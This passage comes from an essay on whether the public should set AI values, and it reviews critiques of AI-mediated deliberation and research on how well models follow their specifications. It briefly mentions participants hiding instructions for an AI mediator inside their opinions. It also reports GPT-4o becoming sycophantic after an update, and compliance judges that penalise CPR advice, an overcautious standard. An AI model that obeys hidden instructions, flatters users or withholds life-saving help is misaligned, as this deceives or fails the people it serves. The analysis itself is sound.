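The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed the experiments that followed the release of GPT-4, including several of those by Konya, Fish, Jarrett and their colleagues. They sorted the uses of language models into summarising what people say, aggregating it, representing individuals and facilitating discussion, and asked how well each use serves six democratic values:

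| Value | What it means | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has an equal right to contribute to the decisions that control political power | In itself |
| Authorisation | People authorise those who act for them and can hold them to account | In itself |
| Participation | Taking part in politics is one of the things that make a life go well | In itself |
| Conciliation | People with opposed interests can live together, because the losers have a clear reason to accept defeat | For its results |
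| Transformation | People change their views by dealing with one another | For its results |
| Collective intelligence | Pooling what people know leads to better decisions | For its results |

The simplest version of the argument is about participation. If taking part is valuable in itself, someone who sends an AI representative instead loses that value, however well it performs. Lazar and Manuali conclude that nobody should automate the parts of the process where this is true. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the models being bad. Although they thought in 2025 that reliable representatives weren't yet feasible, they grant that an accurate one might serve a voter better than many politicians do, and they say the experiment is worth running.

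Lazar and Manuali's objection about transformation has two parts. First, an agent built from one survey treats a person's opinions as fixed, which a developer could remedy by surveying the person again. Second, the person never meets anyone who disagrees, which is harder to remedy. Some transformation can still happen when people delegate to agents. In Anthis and colleagues' study, people changed their preferred budgets while they watched their agents, but the other members of their groups were simulated. Lazar and Manuali want people to see a matter from the point of view of someone who actually holds the opposing view.

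The argument about conciliation also applies to AI mediators. People who lose a majority vote can count the votes, and under the Schulze rule they can get the rankings and repeat the calculation. But if a language model writes the group's statement, running it again with a different random seed may produce a different statement, and there is no formula from the opinions to the text that anyone can inspect. When the decision matters enough, people will also try to manipulate the model, for example by hiding instructions to it in their opinions. Lazar and Manuali ask what reason the minority would then have to accept the result. They add that a generated statement may win approval because it is vague enough to hide a disagreement. They also compare participants in these experiments to jurors, since most of the questions hardly affect them.

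This is a strong objection to the procedure that Anthis and colleagues tested, in which a model's last draft became the result without a vote. It is weaker against the Habermas Machine, where participants choose the winner by ranking statements under a published rule. The model controls which statements they see, but a human chair who drafts the motions has similar control, and nobody can rerun the chair's reasoning either. Organisers could also let participants add their own statements. Lazar and Manuali would answer that people can hold a human accountable, and that different people's biases tend to cancel out, while a single model can repeat the same bias in every group that uses it. That seems right, and it is a reason to be more careful with a mediator the more groups it serves.

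*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler and Evans, 2026) makes the best case on the other side. It starts from what Fishkin calls a trilemma, in which broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality tend to undermine one another. A citizens' assembly, for instance, allows deliberation and gives people a fairly equal chance of selection, but very few take part. Tessler and Evans think an AI mediator could ease the conflict by handling more people, treating their views fairly and bringing trustworthy information into the discussion, though they say this still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances. If they are right, refusing the mediator keeps people from participating, which is a loss by Lazar and Manuali's own standards.

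Lazar and Manuali doubt that it would bring many people in. They think the main obstacle is that voters don't want to spend the time, rather than a shortage of facilitators. They also suspect that people compromise more readily in person, an effect that an online tool can't reproduce. Both points are plausible, but the second applies to video calls as much as to AI.

They are much more favourable to language models in the informal public sphere, which they define as the unstructured discussion in which people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. A model could moderate content or reorder a social media feed to discourage extremism. It could translate or simplify text for someone who struggles with the national language, give advice that is hard to find on government websites, or argue patiently with a conspiracy theorist. They would even welcome Konya and colleagues'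 dialogues as a way for citizens to discover what others believe, provided that the dialogues aren't presented as settling anything.

They accept AI summaries of public consultations in principle, since officials can't read everything and are biased too. But the models they looked at tended to reproduce common points and miss rare ones. A summary could therefore leave out a few people who explain how a policy would seriously harm them, and still look reasonable to anyone who hadn't read their letters.

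### Abilities that people lose if machines deliberate

Another argument is that deliberation benefits the people who take part. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compares it to exercise. Tang imagines trying to top a gym's leaderboard by sending a robot to lift the weights. The robot gets the top score, but Tang gets no stronger. People also make friends at the gym, which the robot can't do for them.

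*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), written for DemocracyNext, develops the comparison into a full argument. It argues that democracies need citizens who can deliberate, that this ability grows with practice and weakens without it, and that software that deliberates for people takes the practice away. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues conclude that organisers should judge a tool by whether it leaves people more capable, as well as by the recommendation it helps to produce. They list seven "deliberative muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability, the least obvious of these, covers sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and being affected by other people's experiences. Their example is the Irish assembly on abortion, where members heard from people whose lives the abortion laws had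 changed. They find it hard to imagine a simulated witness having the same effect.

To sort good tools from bad ones, they borrow a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which asks what happens when someone takes the tool away. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, so the abacus is "complementary". A tool is "competitive" if the ability declines once people lose the tool. Chwalisz and colleagues sort the costs of automation in a similar way:

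- Transcription, translation and scheduling cost participants almost no practice.
- A first summary that participants then correct costs them some practice, which may be worth it for the sake of speed or reach.
- Software that makes sense of the discussion for the group, or replaces the meeting between people, destroys what the process was for.

A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, a tool called Dembrane gave each member a summary in their own language. A facilitator checked the summary first, and the group could revise it together. (One of the paper's four authors co-founded Dembrane.) By contrast, facilitators have noticed that groups lose energy when software sorts their ideas into themes and presents the result as "what you said".

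AI representatives fail the test completely, because the person represented uses none of the seven abilities. Chwalisz and colleagues are nearly as harsh about the Habermas Machine, which they say removes the friction between people. They would hardly call the result deliberation. Tang has also applied the gym comparison to it, describing it as software that builds digital twins of people and has them deliberate, but that description fits AI representatives better. Users of the Habermas Machine write an opinion, criticise a draft and rank the alternatives, which must exercise at least self-reflection and reasoning. They do without dialogue and most of what the paper calls vulnerability. The argument therefore applies partly to AI mediators, and how much depends on what else the participants do.

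The same concern applies to some human facilitators. If a professional runs every conversation, members may not get better at running one themselves. Chwalisz and colleagues accept this and want facilitators to withdraw gradually as a group becomes able to manage without them.

Reasonable evidence suggests that taking part in an assembly changes people, at least for a while. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* used the lottery for Lisbon's citizens' assembly as a natural experiment. Two full days in the assembly increased people's political knowledge and their belief that the political system responds to citizens, and made the issues they discussed more important to them. The researchers looked for spillover from these effects and found no evidence of it. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review, reports that minipublics tend to change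 their participants in the short run, but that it is unclear how long the changes last or whether they reach the wider public.

Evidence that people lose abilities when AI does the work is more indirect. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which using AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks made people perform worse once they no longer had it. But political discussion is a different kind of task, and they admit that few deliberation tools have gone through a test like Krakauer's. Their judgments of particular tools are mostly reasoned guesses, and they leave measuring the seven abilities to future research.

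The main weakness of the argument is that few people get this practice. Michels (2011), in *Innovations in Democratic Governance*, found that only participants notice the benefits of citizen participation, and that they are often few, so the benefits to individuals are much better established than the benefits to democracy. DemocracyNext counts over 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide, which at a hundred members each would be about 100,000 people. An AI representative takes no practice away from someone who would never have been invited to an assembly, and Leike's simulated minipublics would mostly handle questions on which no real assembly would ever meet.

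The gym comparison also leaves out people who lift something because they need it moved, and who would happily let a machine do it. A public that has to decide how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager wants a good answer as well as practice at deliberating. Chwalisz and colleagues ask what to do when a tool produces a measurably better recommendation that participants understand but couldn't have written, and say there may be no single answer.

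Enríquez and colleagues accept much of the argument, but not that it rules AI out. They prefer assisted deliberation to liquid democracy, in which people can hand their vote to somebody they trust, because assisted deliberation makes it easier for people to take part themselves. They leave open the danger that a council that can buy a simulated public for a few pounds may stop paying for a real one. People would then lose practice they would otherwise have had.

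### Conflict, power and lasting groups

Hahrie Han and Henry Farrell, who study politics, think enthusiasts for AI and democracy start from the wrong picture of democracy. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post about their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell says that many people in AI would prefer a version of democracy without the politics. He writes that real democracy involves a struggle over power and resources. At its best, it keeps that struggle peaceful and also produces some good policies.

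Farrell and Han argue that people mostly form their political views in groups with conflicting interests, such as unions, churches, parties and movements. A group that loses will keep to the rules only if it has some chance of winning later, which requires relationships that outlast any one decision. Minipublics lack these relationships because their members arrive as individuals, discuss a question that often doesn't affect them much, and go home. Farrell and Han conclude that minipublics can supplement organised politics but can't replace it, and that researchers should pay more attention to what AI does to organised groups.

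One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families joined them, and it took a decade to reach a formula that most of those involved could accept. Another is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, mosques, childcare providers and rural organisers. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were outraged and others were pleased, and the coalition could easily have split. But its leaders had spent years negotiating their differences in regular meetings, and they stayed together long enough to help pass a large package of social legislation the following year. Strangers brought together by a lottery for three weekends would have had much less reason to stay together.

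Farrell also draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin to explain the limits of a minipublic, which represents the public as a map represents a country, by resembling it. OpenAI can learn roughly what the public would say from a representative sample. But the public hasn't authorised the sample to act for it, can't vote it out, and can't complain to it afterwards, because its members will have dispersed.

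This criticism applies to AI mediators and AI representatives, and almost as much to an ordinary citizens' assembly with human facilitators and paper ballots, so it isn't really a reason to prefer human minipublics to artificial ones. AI representatives do make the problem worse in one respect, because an agent can speak for an isolated individual without an organisation behind it. But Farrell and Han think something like the Habermas Machine might help the members of an organised group find a common purpose, though nobody has properly studied this use.

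Defenders of minipublics can answer that the Irish assemblies never replaced politics. The Oireachtas set the question for the assembly on drugs, and elected politicians, with parties behind them, had to decide what to do with the recommendations. A lottery also reaches people whom no organisation represents, such as those who confide in a chatbot. Kidney patients, by contrast, had doctors and families to argue for them. Farrell and Han themselves point out that organised groups can do terrible damage, as when some civic associations helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. The criticism probably shows at most that a minipublic needs a connection to some body that people can compete to control and vote out. Ireland's assemblies have that connection, but an exercise that a company commissions for its own use doesn't.

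### Consensus as a pattern in the votes

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), a study by a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, examines Polis, the voting website that Anthropic used for its public constitution. Connor argues that Polis's developers have changed what "consensus" means. People in a discussion reach a consensus by talking until they agree, whereas Polis calculates one from the votes of people who need not have talked to each other.

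Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, said it dropped Polis after one experiment. The software had identified a consensus, but the association couldn't see how the statements in it were connected and didn't know what the group had agreed on. It was also worried about data protection because Polis is American. A list of popular statements may not form a position that anyone holds, as the vaccine answers in Konya and colleagues' process also showed.

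Connor compares how the founders explain their design to different audiences. Colin Megill told a conference on democracy that Polis has no reply button because most people on social media read without writing, and voting takes much less effort. He had earlier given another reason on the Polis blog, which was that without replies, the data form a table that machines are very good at analysing. Christopher Small, his co-founder, told programmers that democracy has a "signal problem", meaning that it is hard to gather information from many people and to reach agreement when that information points in different directions. Connor objects that this treats political conflict as noise hiding an agreement that already exists. If people think of consensus this way, it seems natural to ask a language model to find it and put it into words.

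The team behind Polis tried this with Claude in 2023, using comments that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had written in 2018 about how to improve the area. Claude sorted the comments into topics, summarised them, and used its own summaries to write new comments that it predicted would win broad agreement. One of the new comments ended, "Our differences make us stronger." Another said people should work for the wellbeing and prosperity of as many as possible.

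The residents' own most popular statements were very different. They wanted competition between internet providers and better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road. By 143 votes to 4, they agreed that more citizens should be involved in the city's development and that developers who profit from it had too much influence. By 509 to 23, they wanted officials with a connection to a project to abstain from voting on it. Claude's versions left out Scottsville Road, the companies and the suspicion of corruption. They were mostly about what "we" should do, while the residents' statements were mostly about what the local authorities and companies should do. Much of the detail disappeared at the summary stage. For example, Claude recorded that people agreed about traffic, but not what they agreed on.

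Connor calls the risk an "illusion of consensus", in which a group believes it agrees but the agreement is too empty to act on. Any AI mediator that writes in the group's name carries this risk. The risk is greater with AI representatives, because the people said to agree may not have voted on the statement or even seen it.

The evidence is limited, however. The team had only six statements from an old model and never showed them to residents, so nobody knows whether people would have endorsed them or found them empty. Connor relied mostly on published talks and papers, and the developers didn't reply to her. The comparison also partly undermines her criticism of Polis. The specific, angry statements had the highest share of agreement in an ordinary Polis vote, so the conflict between residents and developers was lost when the language model wrote its statements, not when votes were counted.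 This supports Enríquez and colleagues' preference for discovering a consensus over generating one. Organisers who generate statements could reduce the problem by asking for concrete demands and letting people vote on the new statements alongside the originals.

### If a developer would otherwise decide alone

All of these arguments compare AI aggregation with people deciding for themselves. But for most rules about chatbots, nobody is offering to let people decide, and the realistic alternative is often a policy team inside the company. This weakens some of the arguments a good deal.

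Lazar and Manuali's argument is weakened the most here. They acknowledge that equality and authorisation matter far more when a state coerces people than when somebody sets conversational norms for a chatbot, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design one. If OpenAI's staff would otherwise write the rule, the public isn't participating anyway, so simulating the public doesn't reduce its participation. Their concession fits rules about a chatbot's manners better than rules about what an AI agent may do with someone's savings or medical records. The point about accepting defeat also still applies in part. When a company makes an unpopular rule, people at least know whom to blame, but a company that says an AI consulted the public can shift some of the blame to people who never decided anything.

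The argument about lost abilities is also weak here, since the public gets no practice when a policy team decides. Connor's criticism still applies to how a developer describes the outcome. The developer shouldn't call a list of statements people support a consensus, though having the list is better than knowing nothing. But if a model has reduced the statements to generalities, the developer can interpret them however it likes, and a specific rule written by its own staff would be easier to criticise.

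Farrell and Han's criticism is stronger here. When OpenAI invited proposals for democratic processes in 2023, it asked how a model should represent disputed views and whether it should criticise public figures. Farrell notes that such questions are a nuisance to AI companies, and that OpenAI left out the ones that matter to their profits, such as who decides on new model releases and who gets the money. OpenAI also said the experiments wouldn't be binding, at least for now. Farrell thinks many of the people who run these projects are sincere and have to fight for resources inside their companies. He expects those fights to get harder as the projects move from finding out what the public thinks to giving it some control.

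## Why the public might not be the right source of AI values

People who debate whether software may deliberate for a public mostly agree that the public should ultimately get its way. Some critics doubt this because they think the public is the wrong body to choose most, if not all, of a model's values. They would object even if every minipublic perfectly represented its population and every model followed the resulting text exactly.

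### The gap that public input is meant to fill

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) starts from the fact that for most disputed questions, such as whether an AI assistant should help people buy meat, nobody has a proof of the right answer. If there were one, a developer could build in the rule and show the proof to anyone who complained. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter to a decision, how much weight each deserves and how to combine them. They also disagree about whether such questions have correct answers, and how anyone would find them. An assistant has to respect law and manners as well as ethics, which adds to the difficulty. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine and still illegal, and people differ on whether morality or law should take priority.

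A developer therefore has to impose rules that it can't show to be right. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Democratic approaches try to fill it with a political justification, that the rules may bind people because everyone affected had a say in them. "Epistocratic" approaches take the rules from moral theories or from experts in them. Constitutional AI is compatible with both, because its principles can come from the public or from philosophers.

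### Would a public choose better rules?

One reason to ask the public is that it might produce better rules. People usually know more about their own lives than an ethicist does, and they are unlikely to choose rules that disadvantage themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible, but they point out that defenders still have to show it, either for public input in general or for a particular decision. Defenders also have to explain votes in which people seem to act against their own interests. (Brexit is one of the examples, though plenty of people would dispute it.)

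Condorcet's jury theorem gives a more mathematical argument. If an odd number $n$ of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With 99 voters, the size of the Irish drugs assembly, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so a larger electorate makes a misinformed public more reliably wrong. The votes also aren't independent if everyone has heard the same misleading witness. Theorists have found versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions, but someone would have to show that these hold for the AI question at hand. The theorem also applies to experts, and a majority of 25 experts who are each right 70% of the time is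 also right about 98% of the time. Finally, the theorem assumes that there is a right answer, but people turned to the public because they doubted that there was one.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley gives an example of what a public might get wrong. More Americans have a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy in the Civil War, and Masley is glad that the main chatbots don't share the positive view. He thinks a model with the views of the median American would also be unsure about evolution.

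Masley concedes that some people may have confused Davis with Thomas Jefferson. If so, the poll is mostly an argument against training on quick opinions, and an assembly that had heard from a historian might well judge Davis differently. Leike's scheme for simulated minipublics would exclude plain questions of fact, such as evolution. But the example is still evidence against the idea that public input will move models towards progressive values. As Masley says, chatbots are already more liberal than most people.

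### Coercion and the freedom to go elsewhere

People can also favour public input, whatever its results, because they think nobody should have to live under other people's values without a say. Steingrüber and Baum think the main danger here is coercion rather than illegitimate authority. A self-driving car with a built-in speed limit restricts its passenger without giving any orders. If anyone is coercing the passenger, it is whoever set the limit.

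To get from this to a case for democracy over expertise, they say, its defenders must establish four claims:

- The rules built into a model can really coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process could justify it.
- Experts could neither prevent it nor justify it themselves.

Steingrüber and Baum see problems with each. If an assistant refuses to order meat, its owner can use another assistant or go to a butcher, so the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket selling only vegan food. This changes if everyone has to shop through the same assistant. Keeping several differently aligned models available would therefore prevent coercion, whoever wrote their rules.

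There is also something odd about being unsure of nearly all values and yet sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum consider this a tension, not a contradiction, because people can be more certain of some values than of others. A harder problem for democrats is that experts might justify a rule without knowing which moral theory is true. The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a method called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". If $p_i$ is the probability that theory $i$ is correct and $C_i(a)$ is how good action $a$ is according to that theory, one should choose the action with the highest

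$$EC(a)=\sum_i p_i\,C_i(a).$$

Suppose the experts give a 30% probability to a theory on which buying meat scores −100 and 70% to one on which it scores +10, while refusing scores 0 on both. The expected score of buying meat is $0.3\times(-100)+0.7\times10=-23$, so the assistant should refuse, although the experts think buying meat is probably fine. Somebody still has to choose the numbers, and a user who would have said 5% instead of 30% will hardly feel less imposed upon. The justification for refusing can't be stronger than the case for weighting theories by probability in this way.

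Democratic procedures need a justification too. A free and equal vote assumes that people should count equally, and some of those affected may reject this. Steingrüber and Baum don't consider this objection decisive, and deferring to experts also rests on contestable assumptions. Their other worry, that the rules everyone can accept may be too few to regulate a model, seems more serious in practice. Whoever adds the rest is imposing values again. The American public's constitution had this problem because it left out the statements on which the two opinion groups disagreed.

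Even if experts chose well, letting them choose might also deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement. Donahue makes this objection to rule by experts in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*. If he is right, a choice of well-designed assistants wouldn't make up for the loss.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on the public alone or on experts alone may not be enough, and they favour hybrids, at least for some uses. The public could decide some kinds of cases and experts could decide others, or the public could name the considerations that matter and experts could add missing ones or veto some. They also want safeguards against monopolies and against models that are all aligned in the same way. A developer would mostly need to know which decisions should go to whom, and Steingrüber and Baum leave that open.

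### One public with many ways of life

Masley calls himself a zealot for liberal democracy, but he distinguishes a pluralist kind from a homogenising kind. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed and stops them from forcing one another into a single vision of the good life. In a homogenising democracy, people look for the values that all good people supposedly share and organise society around them. Masley imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. If the Muslims wanted to buy land for a mosque, they would probably lose the vote, even though the mosque would take nothing from the Catholics' worship.

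He sees the same impulse in the demand that chatbots represent the majority. He thinks that deliberation is a great way to make specific government decisions, but that extending it to all of everyday life implies that everyone must eventually agree on every contested value. He would prefer radically different communities to have powerful models of their own, none of them presented as representing all good people.

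This is a good objection to a public constitution that tries to settle everything, but a weaker one to a constitution that settles only what people must share. The public can also choose pluralism, for example by telling a chatbot to adapt to its user's religion. A developer's constitution homogenises too, because one company's document already governs how the same model talks to Catholics, Muslims and atheists. Masley says he isn't especially bothered that models omit conservative values he considers incorrect, but his argument depends on those values being incorrect rather than on pluralism, so it gives a conservative user no reason to accept the result.

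Masley also quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about an outside ethics board of nine members that Google set up. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and people campaigned against her over remarks about gay and transgender people. The board collapsed within a week. Suleyman concluded that people must learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. Masley answers that he has no interest in the Taliban's views on what values a chatbot should have. Any company that gave real power to a representative group of the public would face a milder version of this disagreement, because some members would hold views that its staff find offensive.

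### Letting users choose

A developer could avoid many of these fights by setting firm outer limits and letting each user choose the rest. This goes further than Masley's separate models for separate communities, since two members of the same church could have different settings. It works well in the meat case, where a vegetarian can tell the assistant never to order meat and a neighbour can order steak without either having to win a vote.

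Self-driving cars are a harder case. If drivers can choose among cars with different speed limits, someone in a hurry will freely choose a faster one. But the safety of a child crossing the road depends on every car that passes, so her parents can't protect her by buying a cautious one. The street needs one limit for all cars, and setting it means trading drivers' time against other people's lives. The freedom to switch to another chatbot likewise protects users, but the person harmed is often someone else, as when a user wants a hundred fake restaurant reviews or a message that will frighten a former partner.

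So nearly everything depends on where the limits are set, and people disagree about that. Even the meat case isn't private to someone who thinks animals have rights, because that person will see the animal as a third party. User choice can therefore reduce the number of collective decisions, but it can't determine which choices are purely the user's own.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and democratic governance. User choice belongs mainly to wider use, while the paper gives governance the main role in settling trade-offs. An essay from New Global Politics likewise treats access as only a partial form of democracy, because democracy also needs a fair way to decide matters of public concern together.

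Someone also has to choose a model's default settings, which many users will presumably never change. OpenAI's exercise gave the public the most influence over these defaults. A defender of user choice would say public input matters least for them.

### When a group's wishes endanger one of its members

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to any AI that does what a group wants, because the group may want to harm one of its members. Under simple majority rule, for example, 51 people in a group of 100 can have the other 49 punished.

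More elaborate procedures can have the same fault in a less obvious place. In one version of coherent extrapolated volition, the ideal that Leike hoped to move towards, a delegate for each person bargains over what a very powerful AI will do. Suppose there are 100 delegates, and that if they fail to agree, the AI carries out the wishes of one delegate picked at random. One of them wants above all to hurt the others. For an ordinary person, the 99 other possible outcomes are worth 10 points on average and this one is worth −10,000. Failure is then worth

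$$0.99\times10+0.01\times(-10{,}000)=-90.1$$

to that person, who would rather accept a certain loss of 80 points. The cruel delegate can demand a great deal simply because the threat is so bad. Someone who only wanted a bigger garden would have no such power.

This matters much less for a chatbot, which people can close, than for a system that controls welfare payments or the police. Masley makes a similar exception, saying that the Taliban's opinions would become relevant if AI came to determine nearly everything on Earth.

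The natural remedy is to give each person rights. If no agreement may include deliberately harming a person, the cruel delegate can't threaten anyone with harm. Aggregation rules that protect minorities don't go this far, because they give weight to groups and can still leave one person unprotected. But the rights need careful wording, because if every person could veto anything that made them worse off, one impatient driver could block the speed limit.

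### Better institutions instead of more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimation and that it overlaps with existing governance. In his view, it also takes resources, which leads to injustice, and is morally short-sighted, which creates further problems. He considers it the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it, such as discriminatory hiring software. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

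Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reply to several of these points in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. They answer the charge of redundancy with the example of a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. A democracy that passed such a law wouldn't have decided that employers may replace translators with AI. On hiring, they think a process that really represented oppressed groups would probably help, but that other remedies may be better.

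Wielinga and Buijsman mainly argue that setting the rules other people live by, without giving them a part in it, is a way of dominating them, so affected people need a voice that decision-makers take seriously. This argument doesn't depend on results, but they also cite an experiment on an algorithm that divided goods among people. Explaining the algorithm's rules didn't make it seem fairer, but letting participants discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. They admit that the participants may just have realised that the division was already the best available.

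Wielinga and Buijsman partly accept Himmelreich's point that the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part effectively. They would pay participants and focus on governance, which requires less work from participants than design. They also accept that some people, including some who receive unemployment benefits because they can't work, will need others to find out and represent their interests. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, also worry about cost and propose indirect democratic oversight, though they think AI could make it easier for people to contest decisions.

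Himmelreich's remedy works best where a public body already controls the system, as with software for welfare payments. A more democratic agency can't change a chatbot's rules until a legislature gives it power over them.

### Who would decide what

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) grant in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that democratisation may have drawbacks, but they call eight sceptical arguments misconceptions. Comparing public input with an ideal alternative is an easy mistake to make. If nobody asks the public or passes a law, the developer chooses the AI's values, and none of the objections shows that the developer has a better right to choose them than the public does.

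The public can still have input on AI values when there are limits on what a majority can impose. Masley's own model of pluralism is a country with a Christian majority that can't force anyone to attend church. A published right of equal access would have given the moderators of Anthropic's project a better reason to reject the ban on users with criminal records, and participants could have read it beforehand.

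| Position | What a public would decide | What others would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Steingrüber and Baum | Some kinds of case, or some steps such as naming the relevant considerations | Experts decide or review the rest |
| Masley | How to handle dangerous weapons, concentrated power and mass automation | Companies and communities choose their own models' values |
| Wide user choice | Limits that protect other people, and perhaps the defaults | Users choose everything else |
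| Himmelreich | Little directly | Agencies and executives, made more democratic |
| Wielinga and Buijsman | Whether and how to use AI that shapes people's lives, with oppressed groups represented | Developers do most of the design work |

Masley and his opponents agree more than their slogans suggest. Both want democratic control where AI affects people who can't opt out, and they disagree mainly about how much of a chatbot's ordinary conversation affects such people.

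## Whether the trained model does what the public meant

Even if people agree on which questions about AI a public should decide, and the public writes down its rules, the trained model can still fail to do what the public meant. The rules may be too short to decide a case. They may cover the case but allow several readings, so somebody has to choose one. Or the rules may be clear, but training may still produce a model that doesn't follow them.

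Public texts are especially likely to leave cases undecided, because vague statements attract wide agreement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, single out a principle in the American public's constitution under which the AI should choose the response with "the most good qualities". Almost nobody would vote against this principle, but it rules out very few responses.

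Vague principles can still steer a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly to do what is "good for humanity". The model detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback, but it had to take its idea of what is good for humanity from its training data. A public that wrote such a principle might get a well-behaved model whose values came mostly from the internet.

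### A friend in danger

Suppose a public text includes the principles "protect privacy" and "prevent harm". A user tells the chatbot that a friend has been saving up her sleeping tablets and has made him promise not to tell anyone. He asks for help writing a message to the friend's sister.

On one reading, a privacy principle should protect secrets like the friend's. Revealing hers could also do harm, because she may stop confiding in the only person she has told. The assistant should therefore decline to write the message and help the user talk to her, ask her directly about suicide and persuade her to see a doctor. On another reading, privacy matters because exposure usually hurts people, and here silence could hurt her far more. The assistant should then write the message and include only what the sister needs to know.

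Someone who takes both principles seriously could adopt either reading, and the two readings lead to opposite answers. In a case this serious, most people would probably want the message sent. They might not if the friend were only drinking too much, or if she were afraid of her sister, and the two principles don't specify when to send it.

Training on both principles doesn't avoid the choice. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe how common training methods add up the scores for different values into one number:

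$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is an answer's score on value $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that value. Suppose the message scores 2 out of 10 for privacy and 9 for preventing harm, while declining scores 9 and 4. With equal weights, declining wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If preventing harm has 70% of the weight, the message wins by 6.9 to 5.5. The public wrote both principles, but the weights, which it never discussed, decide what happens to the friend. Bao and colleagues also object that in a sum like this, a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another.

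### How often models follow their developers' rules

Researchers have mostly tested whether models follow developers' texts, which are longer and more carefully drafted than any the public has written so far. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies a deliberately minimal standard, that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules when the developer's model is the judge.

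The researchers split three developers' documents into 118 statements. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, and they kept 20 per statement and checked a small sample by hand. A judge model then assessed whether each answer complied with the statement, given some examples of good and bad answers.

| Developer | Statements | Prompts | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
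| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

Google's low score may partly reflect the choice of document. The rules were written in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Google presumably didn't train its later models on them. The scores also don't measure how often models break their rules in ordinary use, because the team picked prompts with a range of ratings so that some answers would comply and others wouldn't.

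Anthropic's models also complied with OpenAI's rules better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Developers train for many of the same things, so a model can follow a document it wasn't trained on. A high score for a model trained on a public text would mean little without a score for a similar model trained on something else. Rules found in only one document are a better test. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, refusals should be about one sentence long, without preaching. OpenAI's models did well on this, while Anthropic's gave long refusals with commentary.

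Some failures came from how the rules were worded. Under one OpenAI rule, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked several answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the rule's wording and the judges' literal reading of it. If a developer used these judges in training, the model might learn to withhold first-aid instructions.

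Training can also fail when the rule is clear. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's published specification. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted feedback signals, so better wording in the specification would hardly have helped.

### When the rules conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases like the friend's. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that required an assistant to trade one value off against the other, including versions in which the user clearly favored one of them. In one request, somebody with 30 minutes before a board meeting asks for a paragraph with no caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve costs.

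Twelve models from four developers answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. At that level, at least two models were at least three points apart. More than 70,000 of over 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

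The team suspected that models disagree most where their rules give the least guidance. To test this, it had three judge models check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, in samples of 1,000 scenarios. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

| Scenarios | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
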